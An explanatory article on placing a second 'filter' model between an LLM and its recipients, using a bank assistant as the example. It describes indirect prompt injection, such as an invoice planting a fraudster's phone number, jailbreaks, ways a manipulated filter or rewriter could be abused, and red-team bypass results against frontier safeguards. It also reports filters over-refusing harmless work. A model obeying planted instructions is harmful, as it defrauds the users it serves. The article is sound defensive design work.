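# Filtering a generative model's output with a second model, run locally or remotely

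## What a second-stage filter is and what it is for

A second-stage filter is a generative model that checks the output of another generative model before anyone receives it. Generative models are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images or code to produce similar material in response to an input. The best-known kind are the large language models (LLMs) behind chat assistants. Generative models sometimes produce output their operators don't want, such as instructions for a crime or somebody's private details. Developers train models to avoid this, but because the training sometimes fails, an operator can also place a second model, set up differently, between the first model and whoever receives its output. The second model can run on the operator's own machines or as a separate service reached over a network.

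A bank might have an automated support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and writes 100,000 replies a day. If a person needed one minute to check each reply, checking them all would take about 208 eight-hour shifts a day, so the bank would like a machine to do it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank customer emails to ask why a card payment failed. The bank's software combines her email (the input) with the bank's standing instructions and her account record, and passes the whole text (the prompt) to the *first model*, the generative model whose output needs checking. The first model generates a reply. Ordinary program code, called the *gate*, holds the reply and sends a copy to the *second model*, or filter model. The second model returns a *verdict*, a judgement in a fixed form, such as the label "safe" or "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1. The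 gate then releases the reply, blocks it, or replaces it, for instance with a note that a member of staff will answer.

The recipient here is the customer, but it can be another program. A request from the assistant to the bank's systems to change a postal address is also an output, and the gate can hold it in the same way.

The filter model judges the reply, and the gate, which is conventional code, acts on the verdict. The gate does the same thing every time it gets the same verdict. Some filters blur this division by rewriting the reply instead of judging it. In *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian*, Clark builds a nearly minimal version, a web page for IBM. The user types a question, one IBM model answers it, and a smaller one, Granite Guardian, checks the answer for risks such as hate speech or personal data. If the filter judges the answer safe, the page shows it. Otherwise,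 the page withholds the answer and shows only the filter's explanation of what was wrong with it.

A *trust boundary* is a line in a system where data or commands need checking as they cross, because one side deserves less trust than the other. The customer's email crosses one when it enters the bank. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation of the finance industry, recommends filtering at information boundaries, especially where data passes from one trust zone to another. The first model's output crosses a trust boundary too. Although the bank owns the model and wrote its instructions, the prompt also contains text from strangers, and the reply deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in the prompt.

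### What the filter should stop

Some users ask for harmful content, such as a bank customer who wants the assistant's help forging payslips for a loan application. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but a *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to break its rules. At a bank, the damage is mostly fraud and embarrassment, but with a general-purpose assistant it can include help with weapons and attacks on computer systems. Such output is the easiest case for a filter, which can often recognise it from the text alone.

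Prompt injection is harder. A *prompt injection* is text in material the model reads that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Suppose a customer forwards an invoice and asks whether it is genuine. The invoice comes from a fraudster and contains a line telling the assistant to give a certain telephone number as the bank's fraud desk. The customer is the intended victim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests and safeguards for the company's newest flagship model, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user who tries to override the operator's instructions. It is more convenient here to use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind, since "jailbreak" already covers users who attack the rules themselves.

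The cause is that current LLMs enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending commands and data separately. They can't do this with a prompt, because the bank's instructions, the email and the invoice all reach the model as one stream of text.

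Finally, a reply can leak confidential data even without an attacker, for example when a look-up returns the wrong customer's record. FINOS advises checking outputs for private information from retrieved documents or the model's training data, and for anonymised details that have become identifiable again. Fixed text patterns can catch details such as email addresses, but FINOS considers them much less effective for private information in general. This is one reason it suggests adding a second model, which it calls an "LLM as a judge", to categorise risks rather than write answers. Simpler code can still help, for example by flagging replies of abnormal length or in an unexpected format, either of which may indicate that someone has manipulated the model.

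These threats differ in what information a filter needs to catch them. The forged payslip is recognizably bad without any context. But an account balance is a leak only if the reply goes to someone other than the account's owner, and a fraudster's telephone number looks like any other. A second model that sees only the text of the reply will miss both, so it also needs the recipient's identity and the bank's real telephone numbers.

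### Why a check outside the first model

The bank might reasonably ask why it should pay for a second model if the first already has safety training. Part of the reason is that some threats arise after training is over. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by the stage of a model's life at which they arise. Corrupted training data does its damage early, while jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaked prompts arise during deployment. The paper lists output moderation and input filtering among the defences for deployment.

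The main reason to use a second-stage filter is that safety training doesn't prevent all harmful output. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the production safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about cyberattacks and 97.3% of those in the high-risk biology category. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59.0% and 5.8%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers built the prompts to defeat the earlier models, and none of these figures describes ordinary traffic. Still, Sol's 5.8% shows that safety training may do little against attacks designed for a particular model. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra's resistance does seem to generalise to some degree, but the test doesn't show how well it will resist attackers who have had months to work on Astra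 itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers plainer requests. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of clearly harmful single requests, again without the production safeguards, and to 99.53% on the company's chat site, where standing safety instructions precede every conversation. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. The higher figure on the chat site is a reason for every operator to give the first model better instructions, which costs almost nothing. However, FINOS does not regard such instructions as a robust control against a determined attacker, since attackers can often get around them or trick the model into revealing them.

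The bank receives so much email that even a small failure rate would lead to regular failures. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts. If one email in a thousand carried planted instructions, the bank would receive 100 of them a day, and at a failure rate of 0.21% one would succeed about every five days. Real attackers may be less skilled than OpenAI's, but they can try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would have a success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra result also gives some idea of how much can get past training and safeguards combined.

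A second model also helps in long conversations. Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations and found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. A filter that checks each reply separately has no earlier concessions to build on. However, it may miss a harm that becomes apparent only across several messages, and the text it reads can also contain instructions aimed at the filter.

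Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) object to this approach in *Safety Beyond the Interface*. They distinguish build-time safety, which developers train into a model, from run-time safety, which comes from monitoring the model in use, and they think external filters are a poor form of run-time safety. Such a filter can examine only the first model's input and output. They argue that by the time it examines a reply, a prompt injection has already succeeded. They would rather use a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text.

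The objection is correct about the model but much less so about the customer, because an injection that has taken over the first model's reply can't do harm through that reply while the gate still holds it. The injection has already done harm if the assistant changed the customer's address while preparing the reply, which is a good reason for the gate to hold requests to other systems as well as replies. The bank can use both a probe and a second model if it has access to the first model's activations, but customers of a remote commercial model usually don't.

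### From moderation classifiers to guard models

Long before companies released chat assistants, websites with public comments used moderation classifiers, fairly small models that learn from labelled examples to score text for abuse, spam or sexual content. Companies could run the same classifiers on their assistants' answers. But the classifiers had learned from people's posts, so they could miss a polite, well-organised answer to a dangerous question, which does not look much like an abusive comment.

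Dedicated guard models came next. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, was a language model adapted to classify both users' prompts and the assistant's responses. ShieldGemma and WildGuard followed in 2024. Khatri and colleagues call separate models of this type the dominant run-time strategy, and they collect F1 scores for several of them from earlier papers. F1 combines the share of bad items a filter catches with the share of flagged items that are actually bad, and a perfect score is 100. On BeaverTails, a test of whether responses are harmful, Llama Guard 2 scored 71.8 and WildGuard 84.4. GPT-4, a general model many times their size, scored 86.1 as a judge. These models are old now, so their scores are mainly of interest as a record of early progress. Useful filters appeared within about a year, though all of them made many mistakes.

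### Filters in the frontier releases of 2026

Filters are now part of the case for releasing the most capable models to the public. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026. They have identical weights, the learned numbers that define a model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, also as two configurations of one model.

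In Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate LLM classifier. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. When it is blocked, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. The general public and vetted users have the same model, but with different safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports no cybersecurity scores for Fable, saying that its classifiers fire so consistently on these tests that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

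Anthropic says jailbreaking the filter is extremely difficult but not impossible. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions did produce one with a weaker model's help. To make the filter this robust, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work as a result.

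OpenAI also uses several layers of defence, which *Path to Astra* (2026) lists as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection after the fact. The system card describes two tiers of classifiers. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model places the response in a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in the high-risk part. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers on Astra's activations. When these detect a warning pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then resumes or ends the answer. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same cases.

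Astra has another monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions and can pause or end a conversation. It resembles a second-stage filter but isn't one, because the model continues working without waiting for the check. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

An outside group, SecureBio, tested the safeguarded version of Astra on biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. These figures combine the model's own refusals with outright blocks, so it is unclear how much of the gain, or of the loss in harmless answers, is due to the filter.

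The bank cannot simply use these filters as they are, because both companies built them to catch catastrophic misuse. They would let through a reply that discloses a neighbour's overdraft. FINOS suggests training a custom judge for sensitive or organisation-specific information, and a bank that does so must first decide exactly what the judge may do with a reply.

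## Choosing what the second model may do

A bank that trains its own judge can limit it to a one-word label or let it write the customer's reply. The main options are these:

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or score | The reply, usually with the email it answers | "Safe" or "unsafe", a category, or a number | The original reply or a prewritten message |
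| Rewrite or redact | The reply and instructions for changing it | New text | The new text, perhaps with no sign of the change |
| Advise | The email or a draft reply | A warning addressed to the first model | A reply the first model wrote after reading the warning |
| Hand over | The reply, usually with the email it answers | A label that sends the case elsewhere | An answer from another model or a member of staff |

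What the second model is allowed to do limits the damage it can cause if someone manipulates it. It reads text from strangers, so the bank should assume that somebody eventually will. If it can return only "safe" or "unsafe", the worst result is a wrong verdict, which either lets a bad reply through, as would have happened with no filter, or blocks a good one. But if it writes the text the customer receives, an attacker who controls it can send the customer anything, even when the first model's reply was fine.

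### Labels and scores

A label is the safest output because it carries so little information, which also protects confidential data. To catch leaks, the bank's filter may need access to account ownership records, and a manipulated rewriter could copy a whole customer record into a reply. A two-valued verdict, by contrast, can reveal at most one bit per reply, and a choice among ten categories at most about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10).

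Categories are worth the extra bits because they let the gate choose a suitable prewritten message. A free-text explanation is riskier. Clark's demonstration for IBM shows web page users the filter's own account of what was wrong, so anyone who manipulated that filter could write to the user through it. The bank should show such explanations only to its staff.

The second model can label responses for later review without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after generating a response. The assessment goes to offline review, and users never see it. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate (the share of acceptable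 cases wrongly flagged) of 1%. These are Anthropic's figures, and they measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Such a label would help the bank find patterns of fraud, but it would come too late for the customer who had already received the fraudster's telephone number.

### How code reads a verdict

The second model produces text, which a parser (ordinary code) converts into a value the gate can act on. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, although its filter checks the user's request before the first model sees it. The filter model may write "Safety: Unsafe; Category: Violence". A regular expression (a pattern for matching text) then extracts one of three labels ("Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial") and any risk categories.

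The published algorithm refuses the request if the label is "Unsafe" and otherwise forwards it. It has no branch for a text in which the parser finds no label, so a programmer who copied it literally would forward those requests too. The bank should instead release the reply only if the parser finds exactly one label and that label is "safe". The gate then blocks the reply if the verdict is empty, breaks off halfway, contains two contradictory labels, or is a refusal to judge. The parser must also match the whole label, since a search for "safe" will find it inside "unsafe".

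A gate that relies on scores can also release a reply by mistake. Suppose it blocks a reply when the risk score is above 0.5. If a calculation fails, many programming languages return a special value called NaN ("not a number"). The comparison NaN > 0.5 is false, so the gate releases the reply. A gate that releases a reply only when the score is between 0 and 0.5 will block that reply.

The gate must block a reply when the filter's verdict is unparseable or missing, because a reply containing text aimed at the filter is more likely than an ordinary reply to disrupt the filter's output. If the gate released such replies, an attacker would only have to cause that disruption, which is easier than getting the filter to classify a bad reply as safe. Blocking them adds a modest amount of work. If one verdict in a thousand were malformed, the bank would have 100 such replies a day. It could run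 the filter once more on each and send the remaining failures to staff.

A correctly formatted verdict may still not make sense. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter model to give a label with an explanation. They found that a reward for matching keywords could favour contradictory answers, such as the label "harmful" followed by an argument that the request was harmless. They changed the reward to require a correct label and an explanation that agreed with it. A parser that reads only the label would not detect such a contradiction.

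If the bank uses other companies' models, its software also has to read their verdicts correctly. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request, the software receives a successful response with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A program that checks only for errors would mistake this for an answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers to base their logic on that field and to assume a generic refusal if the accompanying details are missing. They also warn that a block in mid-answer can leave a half-written request to another system, such as part of an instruction to change a bank customer's address. The program should drop any such request.

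### Rewriting the output

Labelling a whole reply as bad is wasteful when only one sentence is bad. For example, if the assistant correctly explains why a card payment failed but adds a neighbour's account balance, the customer would be better served by the same reply without the balance.

HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security for AI models, has a US patent on a design of this kind. Patent 12,111,926, "Generative artificial intelligence model output obfuscation", was issued on October 8, 2024, according to *HiddenLayer, Inc*, Trea's list of the company's patents. IPAuthor's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation* (2026) reproduces its main claims. HiddenLayer has separate patents on blocking outputs and on redacting personal information.

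In one version, software passes a prompt it receives to the first model and determines that the output is malicious or undesired. It then sends at least part of that output to a second, different model with "obfuscation instructions". These may include how to change the output, what to delete, or how to make it comply with a policy. The requester receives the second model's text. Other claims start from a malicious prompt instead of a bad output. In one version, the second model gets the original prompt and writes a new answer without seeing the first answer. The patented method also blocks some requesters by their network address.

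HiddenLayer filed a broader version without the address blocking, application 18/806,572, on August 15, 2024, about eight weeks before the patent issued. Three of its four independent claims put a proxy, a program that relays messages between the requester and the model, in the first model's environment. One of these three also puts the second model in a different environment. Developers of labelling filters must also decide where to run the second model.

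The examiner rejected all 22 claims on March 7, 2026, on several grounds:

- The claims were not distinct enough from those of HiddenLayer's existing patent.
- They covered an abstract idea. The examiner compared the rewriting step to a person striking social security numbers out of a spreadsheet on a supervisor's instructions.
- An earlier patent had already described six of the claims. In that patent, software gives a language model a faulty code sample and the error it caused, and the model produces a new version.
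- The other sixteen claims were obvious combinations of earlier work.
- Four claims were unclear. Two of them referred to content "which requires modification" without saying whether this meant a misspelling, sensitive data or a breach of policy.

The rejection is non-final and does not cancel the patent already granted. HiddenLayer responded to it on March 26. Neither the patent nor the application is evidence that the design works, because an inventor can patent a method without measuring how often it removes the harm or damages a good answer.

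The complaint about unclear wording would apply to many rewriting filters. The bank has to tell the model what to remove and what to leave alone, not just ask it to fix whatever needs fixing. Even then, the model may alter a date or an amount while tidying the sentence around it.

The larger problem is that text in the first model's reply can manipulate the rewriter. Suppose the reply quotes the fraudster's invoice and correctly calls it suspicious, but the rewriter follows the instruction in the quotation and produces a friendly message giving the fraudster's number as the bank's fraud desk. To prevent this, the bank would have to pay for a third model call that checks the rewritten reply and returns only a label.

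Redaction by position is safer. The second model returns the start and end of each passage to remove, and ordinary code replaces those passages with a fixed mark such as "[removed]", so a manipulated filter can delete text but can't add any. Deletion can still do harm, for instance by removing "do not" from "do not share your PIN". The gate can reduce this risk by accepting a cut only if the removed text looks like an account number, amount or address, and by blocking replies that would need any other change.

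### Advising the first model

Huang and colleagues object to labels for a different reason. A flagged request usually gets a standard refusal. They call this "hard gating" and argue that it refuses too much when the filter's rules are stricter than the first model's. In their alternative, the filter model reads the user's request and returns a label with a short explanation. If there is a concern, the software puts the explanation in front of the request and sends both to the first model, which is the only one that can refuse.

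They trained a filter model called GuardAdvisor for this job and tested it on 8,774 requests, of which 3,063 were harmful. It handled 95.08% of the harmless requests and 85.95% of the harmful ones correctly, an average of 90.52%. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's filter model, caught 96.09% of the harmful requests but passed only 57.08% of the harmless ones, which shows why they worry about needless refusals. But Granite Guardian, as a plain classifier, averaged 90.57%, and WildGuard averaged 90.37%. GuardAdvisor had a harder task, because its explanation also had to be right. Still, these results suggest that much of the over-refusal comes from particular filter models and not from labelling itself.

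The advice did improve some answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the first model, and on requests with typing errors and similar noise, a judge preferred the answer written with GuardAdvisor's advice in 63.11% of comparisons and the unadvised answer in 34.29%. On requests that called for honesty about the model's limits, such as one for live weather data, the split was 68.79% to 28.03%. Advice from GPT-4o, a much more general model, made the answers to noisy requests worse on balance. GuardAdvisor increased response time by 2% to 10%, depending on the first model and the share of harmful requests.

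These comparisons covered harmless requests, so they don't show how often a first model complies with a harmful request after a warning. The main weakness of advice as a safeguard is that the model that may fail still makes the decision. If a jailbreak has got it to disregard its developer's rules, it may disregard the warning too.

Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches by blocking requests labelled "Unsafe" and adding a safety report to the start of the rest. With a small, fast filter model, the success rate of one family of attacks on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 75% to 14%. The success rate of another family, used against Qwen3-Thinking, fell only from 100% to 69%. A slower version, in which the filter model could call several analysis tools before deciding, reduced these rates to 3% and 54%. The figures combine outright blocks with refusals after a safety report, so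 the effect of the reports alone can't be determined.

Advice can also mislead the first model. In one of the paper's cases, the fast filter wrongly labelled a disguised request about identity theft as safe, and the first model's reply praised the request and offered to help improve it. The paper doesn't show how the model would have replied without that label, but a false "safe" label seems worse than no advice. A manipulated adviser could also pass instructions to the first model through the text of its advice. The fast version limits this risk by filling a fixed template with the label and categories, about 28 tokens (word fragments) in all, while the slower version writes freely and at much greater length.

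Both systems check requests, so a bank would have to adapt them to check replies. The second model could comment on a draft to help the first improve it, but the gate would still have to hold the revision and check it.

### Handing the case to another model or a person

Anthropic's 2026 models send many flagged requests to a fallback model, though the details vary by model and subject. With Opus 5.5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, while those on biology or on building frontier language models go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback. Anthropic explains that Fable 5's flagged biology requests also go to Opus 5 because Opus 5 can give less help to a malicious user. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the newer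 Fable 5.2 still passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and that an independent evaluator saw this happen with a defensive request for a plan to harden an application.

In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the one that answered. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can cause a switch. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to request the fallback themselves. They get the refusal if they don't, or if the fallback model is overloaded.

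Anthropic's Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models. After AI researchers complained, the company told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. If users don't know that a weaker model answered, they can't judge how far to trust the answer, and testers may credit the result to the wrong model. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to *Fallbacks*, part of its documentation.

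Attackers learn from a visible notice that the filter has detected them. The bank can limit what else they learn by using the same wording for every block, but then the notice won't help honest customers who want to know what to change.

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the first model's ability, as with exploits or biological weapons. It would do little for the bank, because even a weak model can disclose an overdraft, and it may be easier to fool with the same invoice. The bank's flagged cases should mostly go to people, who can telephone the customer or look up the fraud desk's real number.

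This is practical only if the filter flags few replies. At one minute each, checking 1% of the bank's 100,000 daily replies would take about two eight-hour shifts, and checking 5% would take more than ten. Staff also need to see the original email and the held reply. If they saw only the filter's summary, anyone who had manipulated the filter could manipulate them too.

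## Choosing how the second model differs from the first

The bank's filter is useful only if it recognises bad replies that the first model failed to avoid. If both models misjudge the same emails, the bank pays for a second check that adds little. The table lists the usual ways to make the second model different. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task.

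| Second model | What it shares with the first | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with another system prompt | All its weights, and so everything it learned in training | Its instructions and the text it receives |
| A model from the same family, fine-tuned to classify | The developer, and probably much of the training data | Its weights, often its size, and its last stage of training |
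| Another developer's general model | Much of the public text that both learned from | Its developer, weights and safety training |
| A dedicated guard model | Public text, and sometimes the underlying model | Training on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text |
| A linear probe | The first model's activations | A very small classifier with its own weights |

### What shared failures cost

Suppose the bank tries both models on a set of difficult emails. The first model writes a bad reply to a share p1 of them, and the filter would let a bad reply through on a share p2. The share on which both fail is

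p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where r is the correlation between the two models' failures. If r is 0, a failure by one model makes a failure by the other no more likely. If r is positive, they tend to fail on the same emails, which is called correlated failure. The formula is just the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, rearranged.

Let p1 be 5% and p2 be 10%. The first term is then 0.5% and the square root is about 6.5%, which gives these results:

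| r | Emails on which both fail | First model's failures that the filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The last row is the worst possible case, because the two models can't both fail on more emails than the first one does. At r = 0.5 the filter stops only a quarter of the bad replies, instead of nine in ten. It still misses only 10% of the difficult emails overall, but 75% of those on which the first model failed, which are the only ones that matter.

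A filter that fails more often can therefore be the better choice. With r = 0.1, a filter that fails on 20% of the emails leaves 1.9% of them with an undetected bad reply, whereas with r = 0.5, a filter that fails on only 5% leaves 2.6%.

### Separately built systems often fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Calculations of its reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. The researchers ran each program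 on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. On two test cases, eight programs failed at once.

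Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in the programmers' knowledge. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. All the faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that programmers in general make mistakes on those parts.

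Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small program and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two researchers called some of the critics' statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across all pairs of 71 models from one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across all pairs of 349 models from another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the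 time, compared with 13% by chance.

These percentages measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of r, which depends on how often the models are wrong together. The questions also tested knowledge, not the detection of harmful text. Still, the models probably wouldn't pick the same wrong answer so often if their weaknesses were unrelated.

A filter judges another model's output, so its similarity to that model can affect its judgments. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Similarly, if both models at the bank treat a husband as always entitled to see his wife's account, the filter could pass the reply that shows him her balance.

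Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this bias with nine judges and 39 other models. The judges had to mark written answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge. The researchers then compared the marks with a measure of how similar each judge was to the model it marked:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

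Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance, so κ is 0 for unrelated models and rises as their mistakes become more alike. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

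Both studies also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy. All these models are now old, so neither study can show whether the trend has continued. If it has, the strongest models of 2026 have even more mistakes in common.

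Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A bank with several filters could make some use of this by blocking any reply that at least one filter flags, but it would also get every filter's false alarms.

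### From a new prompt to a new developer

Using the first model again with a different system prompt is the easiest option. The bank needs no new supplier, and the filter is exactly as capable as the model it checks. But researchers have shown that filters sharing the first model's weights can fail together with it. A new prompt may not change much, either. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and others that changing a model's prompt or the randomness of its output did not eliminate the sameness in its writing.

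Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a filter can work well even if it comes from the same family as the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters of this kind. The company guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two fine-tuned copies of the same model, one to check inputs and one to check outputs. On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input filter added, and 0.5% with both filters.

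Filters derived from the first model stopped about 96% of the attacks that had beaten it. Some of this success came from refusing too much, as the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site. A later version did even better on the same sample while wrongly refusing only about 1.7%, though its success rate is probably inflated because the attackers never had a chance to work on that version. Even so, a filter from the same family as the first model can be useful if the developer trains it properly for the job.

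A second model from another developer should fail on somewhat different cases, but the benefit may be modest. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after controlling for accuracy and other features. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2 points, a smaller effect than making one of the models moderately more accurate.

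Products with different names may use the same model. On the smaller leaderboard, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. The bank should ask a supplier which underlying model its filter uses and, whatever the answer, compare the two models' mistakes on the bank's own emails.

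### Dedicated guard models

The bank can avoid training its own guard model by using an existing dedicated one. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard (now in its fourth version), Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard among recent examples.

Alibaba built Qwen3Guard, a typical filter model, on its general Qwen 3 model, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (weights). According to *Safety first*, a guide from OVHcloud, which rents out the smallest and largest versions, Qwen3Guard labels text "Safe", "Controversial" or "Unsafe" and names one of nine categories. A bank whose first model is a Qwen 3 might not notice that this filter comes from the same family.

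Users can ignore some of the categories but can't change them, and the one for personal information covers financial details in general, including those that customers request about their own accounts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes rules written by the operator, along with the text to be judged. The bank would still have to supply either model with the ownership record.

Lek and colleagues criticise how most guard models are trained. The models learn only to predict the right label, so they can succeed by reacting to a few key words. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined how a request was labelled, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the label, which is a worrying weakness for a bank's filter.

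Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and compares the two:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard gives a score, and a positive score means "unsafe". Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank on seven tests, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. Its design differs from that of an ordinary language model more than most filters' designs do, so it might fail on different cases from the model it would guard, but the researchers did not test this.

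### Why Anthropic fine-tunes its filters

An operator can turn almost any general model into a filter by describing the task in a prompt. Anthropic tried this before it trained its own filter. Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for fine-tuning instead: the company can fix a weakness by adding training examples, and a specialised model can be smaller and so cheaper to run.

One study compared prompted and fine-tuned filters on attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. The prompted filters used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a plain description of the task, instructions to reason first, or 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned filters used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the fine-tuned filters in place, the system stopped more than 95% of the attempts, while the first model's safety training alone stopped 14%. The prompted filters all stopped fewer attempts, cost more, and refused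 more ordinary requests. Adding examples to the prompt helped, but the filter has to process all of them each time it runs.

These were Anthropic's own comparisons on models from 2024. Current models follow long instructions better, so the gap may have narrowed. But the method is still instructive for anyone who wants to train a filter:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should block and what it should allow.
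2. A model without safety training generates example requests and answers for every item on the list.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and disguises some of them as jailbreaks.
4. The developer fine-tunes the filter on the results, together with a large stock of harmless text.

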